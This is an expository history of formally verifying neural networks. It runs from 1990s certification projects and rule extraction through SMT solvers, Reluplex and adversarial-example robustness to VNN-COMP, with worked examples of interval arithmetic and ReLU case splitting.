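# Predictions about formally verifying neural networks, and how they turned out, from the 1990s to 2026

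## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The field combines machine learning with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Since the 1990s, researchers have made claims about whether anyone could produce such proofs and whether they would remain feasible for larger networks. Judging those claims takes care because people have used "verified" and "scales" to mean quite different things.

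### A network is a formula

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. In an image classifier the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the outputs are one score per label, with the highest score deciding the answer. Between the two sit layers of units. Each unit multiplies every value from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

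ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training sets them and they stay fixed afterwards, so a verifier has the complete formula. But it is surprisingly hard to learn much about how the network behaves just from having the formula.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two examples of tiny networks. The first computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), and a little algebra shows that this is always the larger of x1 and x2. The second has the same three ReLUs but weights like 0.33 and 1.13, which are typical of trained networks. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It looks like a rough version of the same function, but three data points aren't enough to establish how rough it is, or for which inputs.

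### The question, and why testing does not answer it

Verifying a neural network means determining whether its output has a property P for every input in a set X. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write this as an implication. If an input x is in X, then the network's output f(x) must be in a set Y of acceptable outputs. A specification states precisely which inputs are under consideration and what must hold of their outputs. For Bollig's second network, one could specify that whenever both inputs are between 0 and 10, the output is within 0.1 of the larger one.

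A specification can also come from engineering. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks that advise a drone how to avoid other aircraft. One of their specifications requires the network to advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

Testing runs a network on many inputs and checks the results, but it cannot cover every point in a continuous range. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to show that a network had no faulty behavior between the tested points. Images are even harder to test exhaustively. A small color photograph of the kind researchers use in benchmarks has 3,072 input values. Testing every combination of just two settings for each value, slightly darker and slightly lighter, would require 2^3072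 images, a number with 925 digits.

Testers can search for failures instead of sampling at random. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how many failures a good search misses. They ran a strong attack, a program that changes an image step by step toward a wrong answer, on classifiers of handwritten digits, and then ran a verifier on the same images. On one network, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1, the attack found errors for 4.11% of the test digits, and the exact figure was 4.38%. On a network trained for changes of up to 0.4, the attack found errors for 39.22% and the exact figure was 48.98%, so the attack missed a damaging change for nearly one digit in ten.

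Proof is limited too, because somebody must write the specification. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls it unrealistic to prove that a network recognizes cats correctly, since nobody can define mathematically which images show a cat. People use learning for such tasks because they lack a definition. They can specify narrower properties. Bollig lists fairness (changing a sensitive feature such as gender never changes a loan decision) and equivalence (a small network always gives the same answer as the large one it replaces).

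The most studied property by far is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input, up to a fixed size, never change the network's answer. For an image x0 with label c and a maximum change ε, the input set X contains every x whose values each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. The property P requires the score for c to stay above every other score. Local robustness concerns only one image and its immediate surroundings, and it doesn't guarantee that c is the right label, which has to be checked separately.

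### Sound and complete

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. Soundness and completeness are independent. For example, a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, even though it never proves or disproves anything.

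The条件 "given enough time" matters in that definition. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it settles only some of the questions. Computers also round numbers, which can make a verifier unsound. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their solver's rounding left true soundness as a goal for later.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains how the field's annual contest discourages wrong answers, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. Even so, the developer of one entrant describes its "property holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, and for larger networks another team used a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Such results may well be useful, but they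 are not proofs, and a forecast about proofs should not be counted as correct because of them.

### An example by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

The quickest way to find an upper bound on y is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and evaluates the formula on those ranges. The sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2. A ReLU turns that range into 0 to 2. Adding two of those ranges gives 0 to 4, so y ≤ 4.

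That bound is sound, since no input can exceed it, but it is twice the true maximum. The sum x1 + x2 reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, while x1 − x2 reaches 2 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, so no input achieves both. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two ReLUs share their inputs. Albarghouthi gives an even clearer example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, yet for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1.

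Checking every case gives the exact answer. Each ReLU is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (it outputs zero), so two ReLUs have four combinations.

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | y equals | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2·x1 | 2, when x1 = 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2, when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2, when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

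When a ReLU's input is exactly zero, both settings give the same output, so the boundary can go with either case. Within each case, the formula has no ReLUs left and is linear. The conditions that define the case are also linear, so standard optimization software can find the maximum quickly. The true maximum across all four cases is 2.

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 3. The property is true, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it because its upper bound on y is 4. Checking the four cases proves it. If the specification is y ≤ 5, interval arithmetic is enough and the case analysis is unnecessary. If it requires y ≤ 1, the case analysis produces a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 2.

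Branch and bound is a middle way. It splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, until every case is proved or a counterexample appears. For example, we can cut the range of x2 in half and run interval arithmetic on each half. For x2 between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 3. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry, so two short calculations prove the specification y ≤ 3. Narrower pieces give tighter bounds. With pieces of width w the bound is 2 + w, so twenty pieces prove y ≤ 2.1, but no finite number of such pieces proves y ≤ 2. Splitting on whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative proves y ≤ 2 with four cases.

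### Why the cases multiply

Two ReLUs made four cases. Three would make eight, and n ReLUs that could each be active or inactive can make 2^n. Katz and colleagues studied collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 has 91 digits. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many of its ReLUs could still be either on or off after bounds on their inputs are computed. In the example, suppose x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both stay between 0.3 and 0.9, so both ReLUs are always on. The network is unchanged, but only one case remains, y = 2·x1, with a maximum of 1.4. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) states that a network with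 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need splitting into on and off cases, will likely be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that all need splitting.

A verifier rarely has to check all 2^n combinations of n undecided ReLUs, so that number doesn't predict the running time, although exponential growth is sometimes a real obstacle. In one digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified, about 121 ReLUs per image remained undecided on average, which made the worst case around 2^121 cases. Their search examined fewer than two cases per image on average, and none for at least half of the images.

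### Scoring a claim about scale

Forecasts in this field usually take the form "verification will (or won't) scale". To score one fairly, it helps to ask about the size of the network, its architecture, the size of the input region, the strength of the property and the amount of computation required.

A network's size alone predicts rather little about how long verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues report an average of 46 seconds per image for a network with 48,064 ReLUs and 312 seconds for one with 500, though both had roughly 300 undecided ReLUs. The difference seems to come from how many wrong labels bounds alone could rule out. On the large network, they ruled out nearly seven of the nine wrong digits, leaving about two to check, while on the small one they ruled out none. The small network also left about 16% of the test images unresolved at the time limit. Training matters as well,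 since two networks with the same layout of 4,804 ReLUs but different training took 3.5 and 136 seconds.

Architecture means the kinds of operations a network contains. The case analysis above works because a ReLU has two linear pieces. Other common functions are smooth curves with no linear pieces, and even the theory is less settled for them. Bollig shows that a broad class of questions about ReLU networks is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always eventually answers them. If the networks may also use certain smooth functions, the same class of questions becomes equivalent to an old problem of Tarski's, whose status is unknown according to the lecture notes.

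Transformers, the architecture behind language models, contain smooth functions and also multiply values together. The ViT benchmark in the 2025 competition, which dates from 2023, consists of two transformers that classify images. Kaulen and colleagues record that its proposers made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, "considering the difficulty of verifying" them. The results tables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still list this benchmark.

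A few entries from the 2025 competition show how far apart these measures can drift:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image (150,528 values) |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Vision transformers of the ViT benchmark | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |

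Whether verification scales depends on the measure. If a tool proves one of the single-pixel tasks on VGG-16, its makers can truthfully say that verification scales to 138 million parameters. A critic can also truthfully say that it doesn't scale, because the ViT transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and still hard enough to serve as a benchmark. The single-pixel proof covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and VGG-16 is made of convolutions (weighted sums over small patches of the image), ReLUs and maximums, all of which break into linear pieces.

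The size of the input region can greatly affect how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues varied only the region's size for one network and one reference input. They proved local robustness in 6 seconds when each input could move by up to 0.01, in 1,331 seconds at 0.05, and in 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1. Making the region ten times as wide made the proof take more than 2,400 times as long. Proofs about small regions may also have little practical value. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the regions verifiers could prove around reference inputs were too small to cover other inputs from the test set.

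The strength of a property is harder to quantify. Local robustness concerns one input, while global robustness requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs, anywhere in the allowed range, get similar outputs. To check global robustness, Katz and colleagues had to encode two copies of the network, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and they could no longer confine the problem to a small region. They managed it only on small networks. Nearly a decade later, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most verification work still considers local robustness. Proving local robustness for a thousand inputs does not prove global robustness, so a forecast that "networks will be proved robust" could be right about the local property and wrong about the global one.

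Proofs also take computing time. The competition gives each task a time limit, caps each benchmark at six hours in total and lets teams choose among rented machines of equal price. The limit for the ViT benchmark was 100 seconds per task. Under that limit, the four-hour proof above would count as a failure, even though the solver proved a true property. The time also adds up over inputs. At 3.5 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight processors to check a full test set of 10,000 digits.

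The fair way to score a forecast is to hold four of these fixed and check how the fifth changed. Forecasters rarely said which four they had in mind, so scoring their forecasts takes some judgment.

### Three different aims

The definitions above most naturally describe proving something about an existing network, trained to do its job well, as it stands. This is the hardest version of the problem, because ordinary training does nothing to keep each ReLU either active or inactive across the inputs being checked, or to keep the bounds tight.

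Researchers can also train a network so that its properties are easy to prove, which they call certified training. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that this became practical once incomplete verifiers were efficient enough to run during training. Training can then push the network toward parameters for which the proof succeeds, but this changes the network and may make it less accurate. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units, and their solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. That was a remarkably large network to verify in 2017, but it had been trained for provable robustness and misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered test images. The result would confirm a forecast that verifiers would reach networks of 100,000 units, but not a forecast that they would reach useful image classifiers of that size.

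Proving things about ordinary code that an AI wrote differs from proving things about a neural network, because the network is only the author and the proof is about a normal program, with instructions that people can read. Such proofs are much older than the field. Albarghouthi traces them to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine always finishes and always computes the factorial of its input. Turing had a specification because mathematicians had already defined the factorial, but there is no such specification for recognizing cats. The same proof works whether a person or a language model writes the routine, and it establishes nothing about what the model will write next.

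## Early claims that neural networks could or could not be verified, 1990 to 2013

In the 1990s, some engineers considered neural networks black boxes that should not be used in safety-critical systems, while others thought anyone with the weights could analyze a network as a compact mathematical function. The question mattered commercially because companies were starting to put networks into products such as medical instruments.

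### Certifying networks for Lloyd's Register

Lloyd's Register, which has certified ships and other engineering since 1760, wanted to offer safety assessments of systems containing neural networks before its competitors did. It also had reason to be careful, since it could be liable if a system it had certified went wrong. It turned to Aston University in Birmingham for a three-year project, which produced two master's theses in its first two years.

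The first, Paven's *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1996), starts from the lack of an established method for validating and verifying such systems. Paven used the draft of IEC 1508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, as his framework and asked where existing assessment methods, such as the British motor industry's MISRA guidelines, stopped applying. One difficulty was that a network learns its task from data, so there is no rigorous specification of what it should do.

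Paven thought that a network looks like a black box only at first sight, and that developers who understand their data well have something closer to a glass box. Under his guidelines, assessors check that the developers worked sensibly at every stage and that the finished network passed its tests. He tried the guidelines on a detector of sleep disorders that was already going on sale, and on an early project to control the ignition timing of engines. He found technical mistakes in both, and neither specification contained a quantitative target. He still concluded that assessors could validate a well-developed network at least as effectively as ordinary software.

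He wrote that a formal proof of the correctness of a neural network application is "in general impossible", and he thought the same was true of conventional software.

Fischer's thesis of the same title (1997) examined the data in more depth, including whether they represent the task, how noisy they are, and whether one input can have several right answers. Fischer also considered how to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose, from an estimated failure rate and error bars around each prediction. This evidence is statistical and holds only while new inputs resemble the old ones. Paven had already warned that error bars don't account for changes in a system over time, such as equipment wearing out.

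The very low failure rates that safety work demands are also hard to demonstrate statistically. Paven describes an experiment in which a vote among 15 networks classified 98.51% of new examples correctly, against 98.40% for the best single network. The vote still got about one example in 67 wrong.

The verdict "in general impossible" still holds for properties that nobody has defined mathematically. For example, no proof can show that a sleep-disorder detector detects sleep disorders until somebody states in mathematical terms what that means. But a computer scientist in Bonn had published proofs of narrower properties of individual networks before the thesis appeared.

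### Proving rules with validity intervals

Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) described a method, validity interval analysis, for extracting if-then rules from a trained network and proving that the network obeys them. Each rule has the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is C", where the box sets a lower and an upper limit on each input. The method analyzes the network as a whole, whereas most others of the time translated each unit into its own rule, which works only if every unit stands for a clear concept.

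To prove a rule, one assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give every unit an interval that must contain its value. The rule's box supplies the intervals for the inputs, and the output's interval contains only values that would break the rule.
2. In the forward phase, use the intervals of each layer to narrow those of the next.
3. In the backward phase, use the intervals of each layer to narrow those of the layer before.
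4. Repeat. If the intervals come to contradict each other, no input in the box can break the rule, so the rule holds. If they stop shrinking first, the question stays open.

The narrowing relies on linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The units in Thrun's networks computed their outputs with a smooth, nonlinear curve. But the curve always rises, so an interval for a unit's output gives an interval for its total input, which is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.

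The small network from the previous section shows what the backward phase adds. Its output is y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and plain interval arithmetic could not prove that y ≤ 3. Suppose, then, that some input gives y > 3. Going forward, neither ReLU can exceed 2. Going backward, two numbers that add up to more than 3, neither of them above 2, must both be above 1. A ReLU whose output is above 1 is passing its input through unchanged, so

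x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 − x2 > 1

Adding these gives x1 > 1, which is impossible. This proves y ≤ 3 without splitting the problem into cases. The same procedure proves y ≤ 2.1 in ten rounds, narrowing the intervals by 0.1 each time, but it cannot prove y ≤ 2, which is also true. The method is therefore incomplete, although it is sound. Thrun explained that it treats each pair of neighboring layers separately, so it does not capture how values further apart depend on each other.

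His main experiment concerned a Mitsubishi robot arm mounted on a table. Some combinations of joint angles would drive the tip of the arm into the table, and he wanted to find rules separating the safe combinations from the unsafe ones. He trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the tip. The paper gives the network four inputs, although the arm has five joints, and lists five hidden units and four outputs. He then picked a random arm position, drew a tiny box around it, and enlarged the box step by step for as long as the analysis could prove that everything inside belonged to the same class. Whenever a random position fell outside all existing boxes, he started a new one.

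Some of the rules were impressively broad. One stated that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, whatever the other joints are doing, and it covered 17.1% of all configurations. But coverage grew slowly:

| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

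The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space completely. Assuming its layers were fully connected, the network had only 49 parameters, yet 10,000 rules did not describe it fully. Thrun concluded that networks may be their own best description, and doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact sets of rules. The proofs also covered only the network, not the arm, so a "safe" box could still contain a collision if the network was slightly wrong about where the tip would be.

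He called the method a promising way to scale rule extraction to deep networks because its rules are exact however large the network is, so errors do not build up from layer to layer as they can with approximate methods. He was right that exactness does not depend on size, but the amount of computation does, and he acknowledged that running many linear programs could be slow. The much faster verifiers of 2018 onward use the same underlying idea of propagating guaranteed bounds through a network layer by layer.

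Mostefa Golea's 1996 complexity results gave a more formal reason for pessimism, suggesting that rule extraction is intractable in the worst case. Two decades later, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, though their proof concerns checking one property rather than describing a whole network. Both results describe the worst case, so neither can be used to predict how long a given network will take.

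### Scaling up by giving up proof

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), published a year after the robot-arm rules, Craven and Shavlik presented a program that they said "scales well to large networks". They objected that Thrun could check a given rule but had no method of searching for concise ones, which seems fair given the 10,000 boxes.

Their program, TREPAN, makes no use of the weights. It runs the network on many inputs, records the answers, and builds a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) that imitates them. A question can take a form such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?". TREPAN always extends the tree at the point where it expects the greatest gain, which it estimates as

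share of inputs reaching that point × share of those on which tree and network disagree

The program uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question, and generates new inputs when there are too few training examples. It stops extending a branch once there is 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs that reach that point.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease records, congressional votes and two tasks involving DNA. TREPAN's trees had at most 15 questions, so a person could read them. They were also more accurate than trees that two standard programs learned directly from the data. On the heart disease records, TREPAN's trees were right 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% and 74.6% for the other programs' trees and 84.5% for the networks.

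The largest networks in these tests had 40 hidden units and the largest inputs had 64 features, so by later standards the evidence that the method worked on "large" networks was weak. The claim is still plausible, because each query takes one run of the network, regardless of its internal structure. The same approach would work on any other opaque program.

TREPAN was never presented as a method of proof. Its trees agreed with their networks on between 85.7% and 95.9% of the test examples. At the low end, the tree and the network disagreed on about one example in seven, and even perfect agreement on the test examples would leave all other inputs unchecked. TREPAN belongs with the statistical methods that some teams now enter in the verification competition, which can handle larger networks than proof can because they give weaker guarantees.

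### Guaranteed bounds for flight control

Some aerospace engineers had an advantage over Lloyd's Register because their networks came with something close to a specification. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski studied networks trained to replace lookup tables in control systems (*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, 2002). The error of such a network is well defined because the table gives the intended output.

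These networks were built from polynomials instead of ReLUs, and the analysis used Lipschitz constants. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input:

|f(x) − f(x0)| ≤ L · |x − x0|

With such a constant, a finite number of tests can support a claim about every input. Suppose L is 3 and an engineer tests enough points that every possible input is within 0.01 of a tested one in each coordinate. If we measure the change in the input by its largest coordinate, every untested output is within 0.03 of a tested one. If all the tested outputs are at least 0.03 inside the safe range, the network is safe for every input.

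The number of tests grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If every input runs from 0 to 1, this spacing needs 50 values per input, which makes 2,500 points for two inputs and 312.5 million for five. A better analysis can reduce the number of points, but a grid is still impractical for an image with thousands of pixels. The idea suited lookup tables because they usually have only a few inputs.

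By 2002, the US Federal Aviation Administration was already qualifying a software tool based on these methods for use on flight-control networks. So at least one regulator was prepared to consider guaranteed bounds on a neural network as evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks are inherently black boxes.

The black-box view persisted a year later. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) wrote that networks did not fit existing ways of developing and certifying software. They thought ordinary training and testing was good enough for most uses, but not for safety-critical ones such as reactor controllers and NASA's adaptive flight controllers. They were less optimistic than Paven. They also found that several experimental approaches were emerging, but none had become dominant.

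These two aerospace papers conflict less than they seem to. Hull and colleagues dealt with static networks, whose weights no longer change. Taylor and colleagues were especially worried about networks that keep learning in operation, because a certificate issued before deployment doesn't cover later changes to the network. Later verifiers made great progress on static networks, so the 2003 conclusion no longer holds in general, though it has held up much better for networks that keep learning.

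### Robot arms and general-purpose solvers, 2010 to 2012

Thirteen years later, Kuper (2016) wondered in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* whether that verdict was still true, and looked for recent work. The first relevant paper Kuper found in the software verification literature was by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, published in 2010.

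The goal was to prove that a network's output always stays within set limits. The method replaces the network with a cruder version, the abstraction, whose possible outputs include all those of the real network. A general-purpose solver called HySAT then checks the abstraction. If the abstraction is safe, so is the real network. If the solver finds an input that makes the abstraction's output unsafe, the program tries that input on the real network. If the real network's output is also unsafe, the input is a genuine counterexample and the search ends. If the real network's output is safe, the program makes the abstraction a little more precise and starts again.

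Thrun had suggested responding to a failed proof by splitting the box of inputs into smaller boxes and checking each one. Pulina and Tacchella instead refined the abstraction of the network. They also added the false alarms to the training data, and the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range.

The test case was another robot arm, with six joints. The network had three hidden units and learned from 141 examples. Training seems to have taken 0.64 seconds, and it had to be quick because the repair procedure retrains the network repeatedly. Kuper pointed out that a beginner's tutorial on handwritten digits already used 60,000 examples and tens or hundreds of units per layer. There were also objections to the problem itself, since ordinary geometry gives the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and outputs can be kept within a fixed range by cutting off values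 outside it.

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) calls Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper the first on automated verification of neural networks. Pulina and Tacchella also co-wrote the survey. It credits Zakrzewski with an earlier analytical approach from 2001, but the claim of priority holds only if Thrun's work is excluded, since his program was proving rules about a robot-arm network in 1994. Thrun's network had five hidden units and Pulina and Tacchella's had three, so the networks in these demonstrations had not grown in sixteen years.

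Pulina and Tacchella next tried to borrow strength from SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Leofante and colleagues give a small example of such a set:

x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0

The solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false statement. The last constraint makes "y > 0" false, so "x > 0" must be true for the middle one to hold. A second component, which handles arithmetic, then checks whether any numbers satisfy x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0. Numbers such as x = 1 and y = 0 do, so the constraints are satisfiable. If no such numbers existed, the second component would report the conflict and the first would try another combination of true and false values.

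To verify a network this way, one writes the whole network as constraints and adds the statement that the property fails. Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the property holds. The difficulty is that each unit adds another "or" between alternatives, and a solver not designed for networks may have to work through their combinations.

Results from this period seem mixed. *NeVer* (2011), which presents Pulina and Tacchella's verification tool, reports that it was effective on realistic case studies. *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (2011) found the constraints hard for the best solvers available, which limited what anyone could verify in practice. In a longer evaluation, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) called network verification both an "outstanding challenge" for SMT solvers and a promising field for them. These findings are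 compatible because the networks were small. Leofante and colleagues later put them at tens of units and conceded that the approach hardly scaled to the deep networks then in use. In 2017, Katz and colleagues described earlier dedicated tools as limited to small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

One explanation for the slow progress is that researchers were using off-the-shelf solvers. In *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*, Kuper (2017) argued that they needed to modify the solver itself to handle the units of a neural network. Kuper was not a neutral observer, since Kuper's group at Intel Labs was sponsoring the Stanford team behind Reluplex, a solver built that way. But the diagnosis was good, and Reluplex soon handled networks with 300 ReLUs. The promise that Pulina and Tacchella saw was therefore real, even though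 it was not fulfilled with general-purpose solvers.

### A safety engineer's question

In 2000, while this research was going on, Ken Firth asked engineers on the University of York's Safety Critical Mailing List for pragmatic advice. He worked with Vega, a company whose clients were asking how to put neural networks and other kinds of machine intelligence into safety-related systems. The usual answer had been not to, at least for safety-critical functions, but Firth found this harder and harder to enforce because customers were pleading for the extra functionality. In 2013, someone researching an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, quoted his message on an online forum.

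Firth wrote that he had no enthusiasm for applying formal proofs to intelligent systems. His reason, which differed from Paven's, was that he could not see how to give assurance about something that changes itself as it learns. He supposed that engineers would fall back on black-box testing, which covers only the version they tested. He also feared that if the safety community kept ignoring the problem, users would go ahead regardless of what the community said.

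That fear was reasonable. By 2017, according to Katz and colleagues, great effort was going into using neural networks as controllers for autonomous vehicles and for collision avoidance in drones, while existing verification tools could handle a few dozen units at best. His doubt about formal proofs was too broad, since proofs about networks with fixed weights were possible even then. But those proofs do not answer his question, because each applies to only one set of weights, and a network that keeps learning needs a new proof every time its weights change.

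## The first dedicated solvers, 2013 to 2017

In the early 2010s, verification tools could handle networks with tens of units, and nobody had a mathematical specification for the tasks that were making neural networks famous, such as recognizing objects in photographs. A 2013 discovery about image classifiers gave researchers a specification they could use, and by 2017 they had built solvers around the structure of modern networks.

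### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a classifier labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r for which

f(x + r) = l

with every pixel still in its allowed range. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Finding the smallest change exactly is hard, so they settled for an approximate search. It still succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, with changes that people can hardly see. The image classifier AlexNet labeled a whole column of their altered photographs as ostriches.

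Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero. The changes also carried over between networks. The team trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples for one and enlarged the changes somewhat. The other network got 43% of these wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength. An attacker may therefore not need the weights of the network under attack.

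This failure was useful for verification because it is easy to specify. Nobody can define mathematically which images show a 3, but local robustness only requires that images very close to a given 3 keep its label. Leofante and colleagues wrote that the discovery of this failure had "recently refueled" a line of research that had until then been motivated mostly by aviation.

An attack can give an upper bound on a network's safe distance, meaning how far an input can be changed without changing the network's output, and a proof can give a lower bound. For example, an adversarial example at distance 0.05 shows that the safe distance is less than 0.05. An attack that finds nothing doesn't establish a lower bound, so it takes a proof to show that the safe distance is at least, say, 0.01.

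Szegedy and colleagues also suggested a way to get such proofs, using the Lipschitz constants that Hull and colleagues had applied to flight control. For each layer of AlexNet, they calculated the most that it could magnify a change in its input. They noted that large values prove nothing either way, but that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". AlexNet's values ranged from 2.75 to 11 for the eight layers with weights, and their product is almost 800,000, not counting the normalization steps in between. This bound could rule out a new label only for changes hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the winning label's lead. The team proposed penalizing large values during training, an early form of the idea behind certified training.

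A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause of adversarial examples was the linear nature of networks. In a weighted sum of thousands of pixels, tiny changes that all push the sum in the same direction add up to a large change. If this is right, the near-linearity that makes networks easy to attack also makes it easier to prove things about them, because solvers handle linear problems best.

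### What researchers expected

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out an agenda that had first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and formed the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Their most optimistic statement about scale was that, if researchers understood well how to extend proofs from components to whole systems, "even very large systems can enjoy certain kinds of safety guarantees". They had in mind successes such as seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, and AI systems made of separate modules whose guarantees combine. A single trained network probably can't be divided into such modules, since Szegedy and colleagues had found that individual units in trained networks were no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

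Russell and colleagues were more cautious about systems that learn. They wrote that "much remains to be done" before anyone could be confident that a system will learn to do what its designers require under realistic conditions. That is harder than proving something about a trained network, so later proofs about trained networks do not refute their claim. They also warned that a verified system can misbehave if its requirements are wrong. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is meant to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

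In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry were more pessimistic about scale. They noted that people had always asked whether formal verification could handle industrial designs, and wrote that "in systems that use AI or ML, the scalability challenge is even greater". They were thinking of whole systems such as self-driving cars, where a proof has to deal with continuous motion, unpredictable people and requirements that are matters of degree. They expected many of the resulting questions to be undecidable in general, so researchers would have to find manageable special cases or accept incomplete or unsound methods.

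They also wrote: "We will need the analogs of SAT, BDDs, and SMT for AI-based systems." These are the general-purpose tools used to verify computer chips and software. One such analog, Reluplex, appeared within seven months. It is an SMT solver for ReLU networks, but it covers only the network and not the car around it. Because object recognition had no specification, Seshia and colleagues proposed specifying the behavior of the whole system instead. The requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is fairly easy to state and does not depend on a definition of a pedestrian.

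In June 2017, four months after Reluplex appeared, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that verifying robustness to adversarial examples was still "in its infancy". "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test," they wrote. Testing shows that at least n inputs cause failures, but security requires some assurance that at most n do. They wrote that a method from Oxford had "scaled to much larger networks, such as ImageNet classifiers" (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs), and that Reluplex "uses LP [linear programming] solvers to scale to much larger networks". "Much larger" describes very different sizes in the two cases, since the networks in the Reluplex experiments had 300 ReLUs and five inputs.

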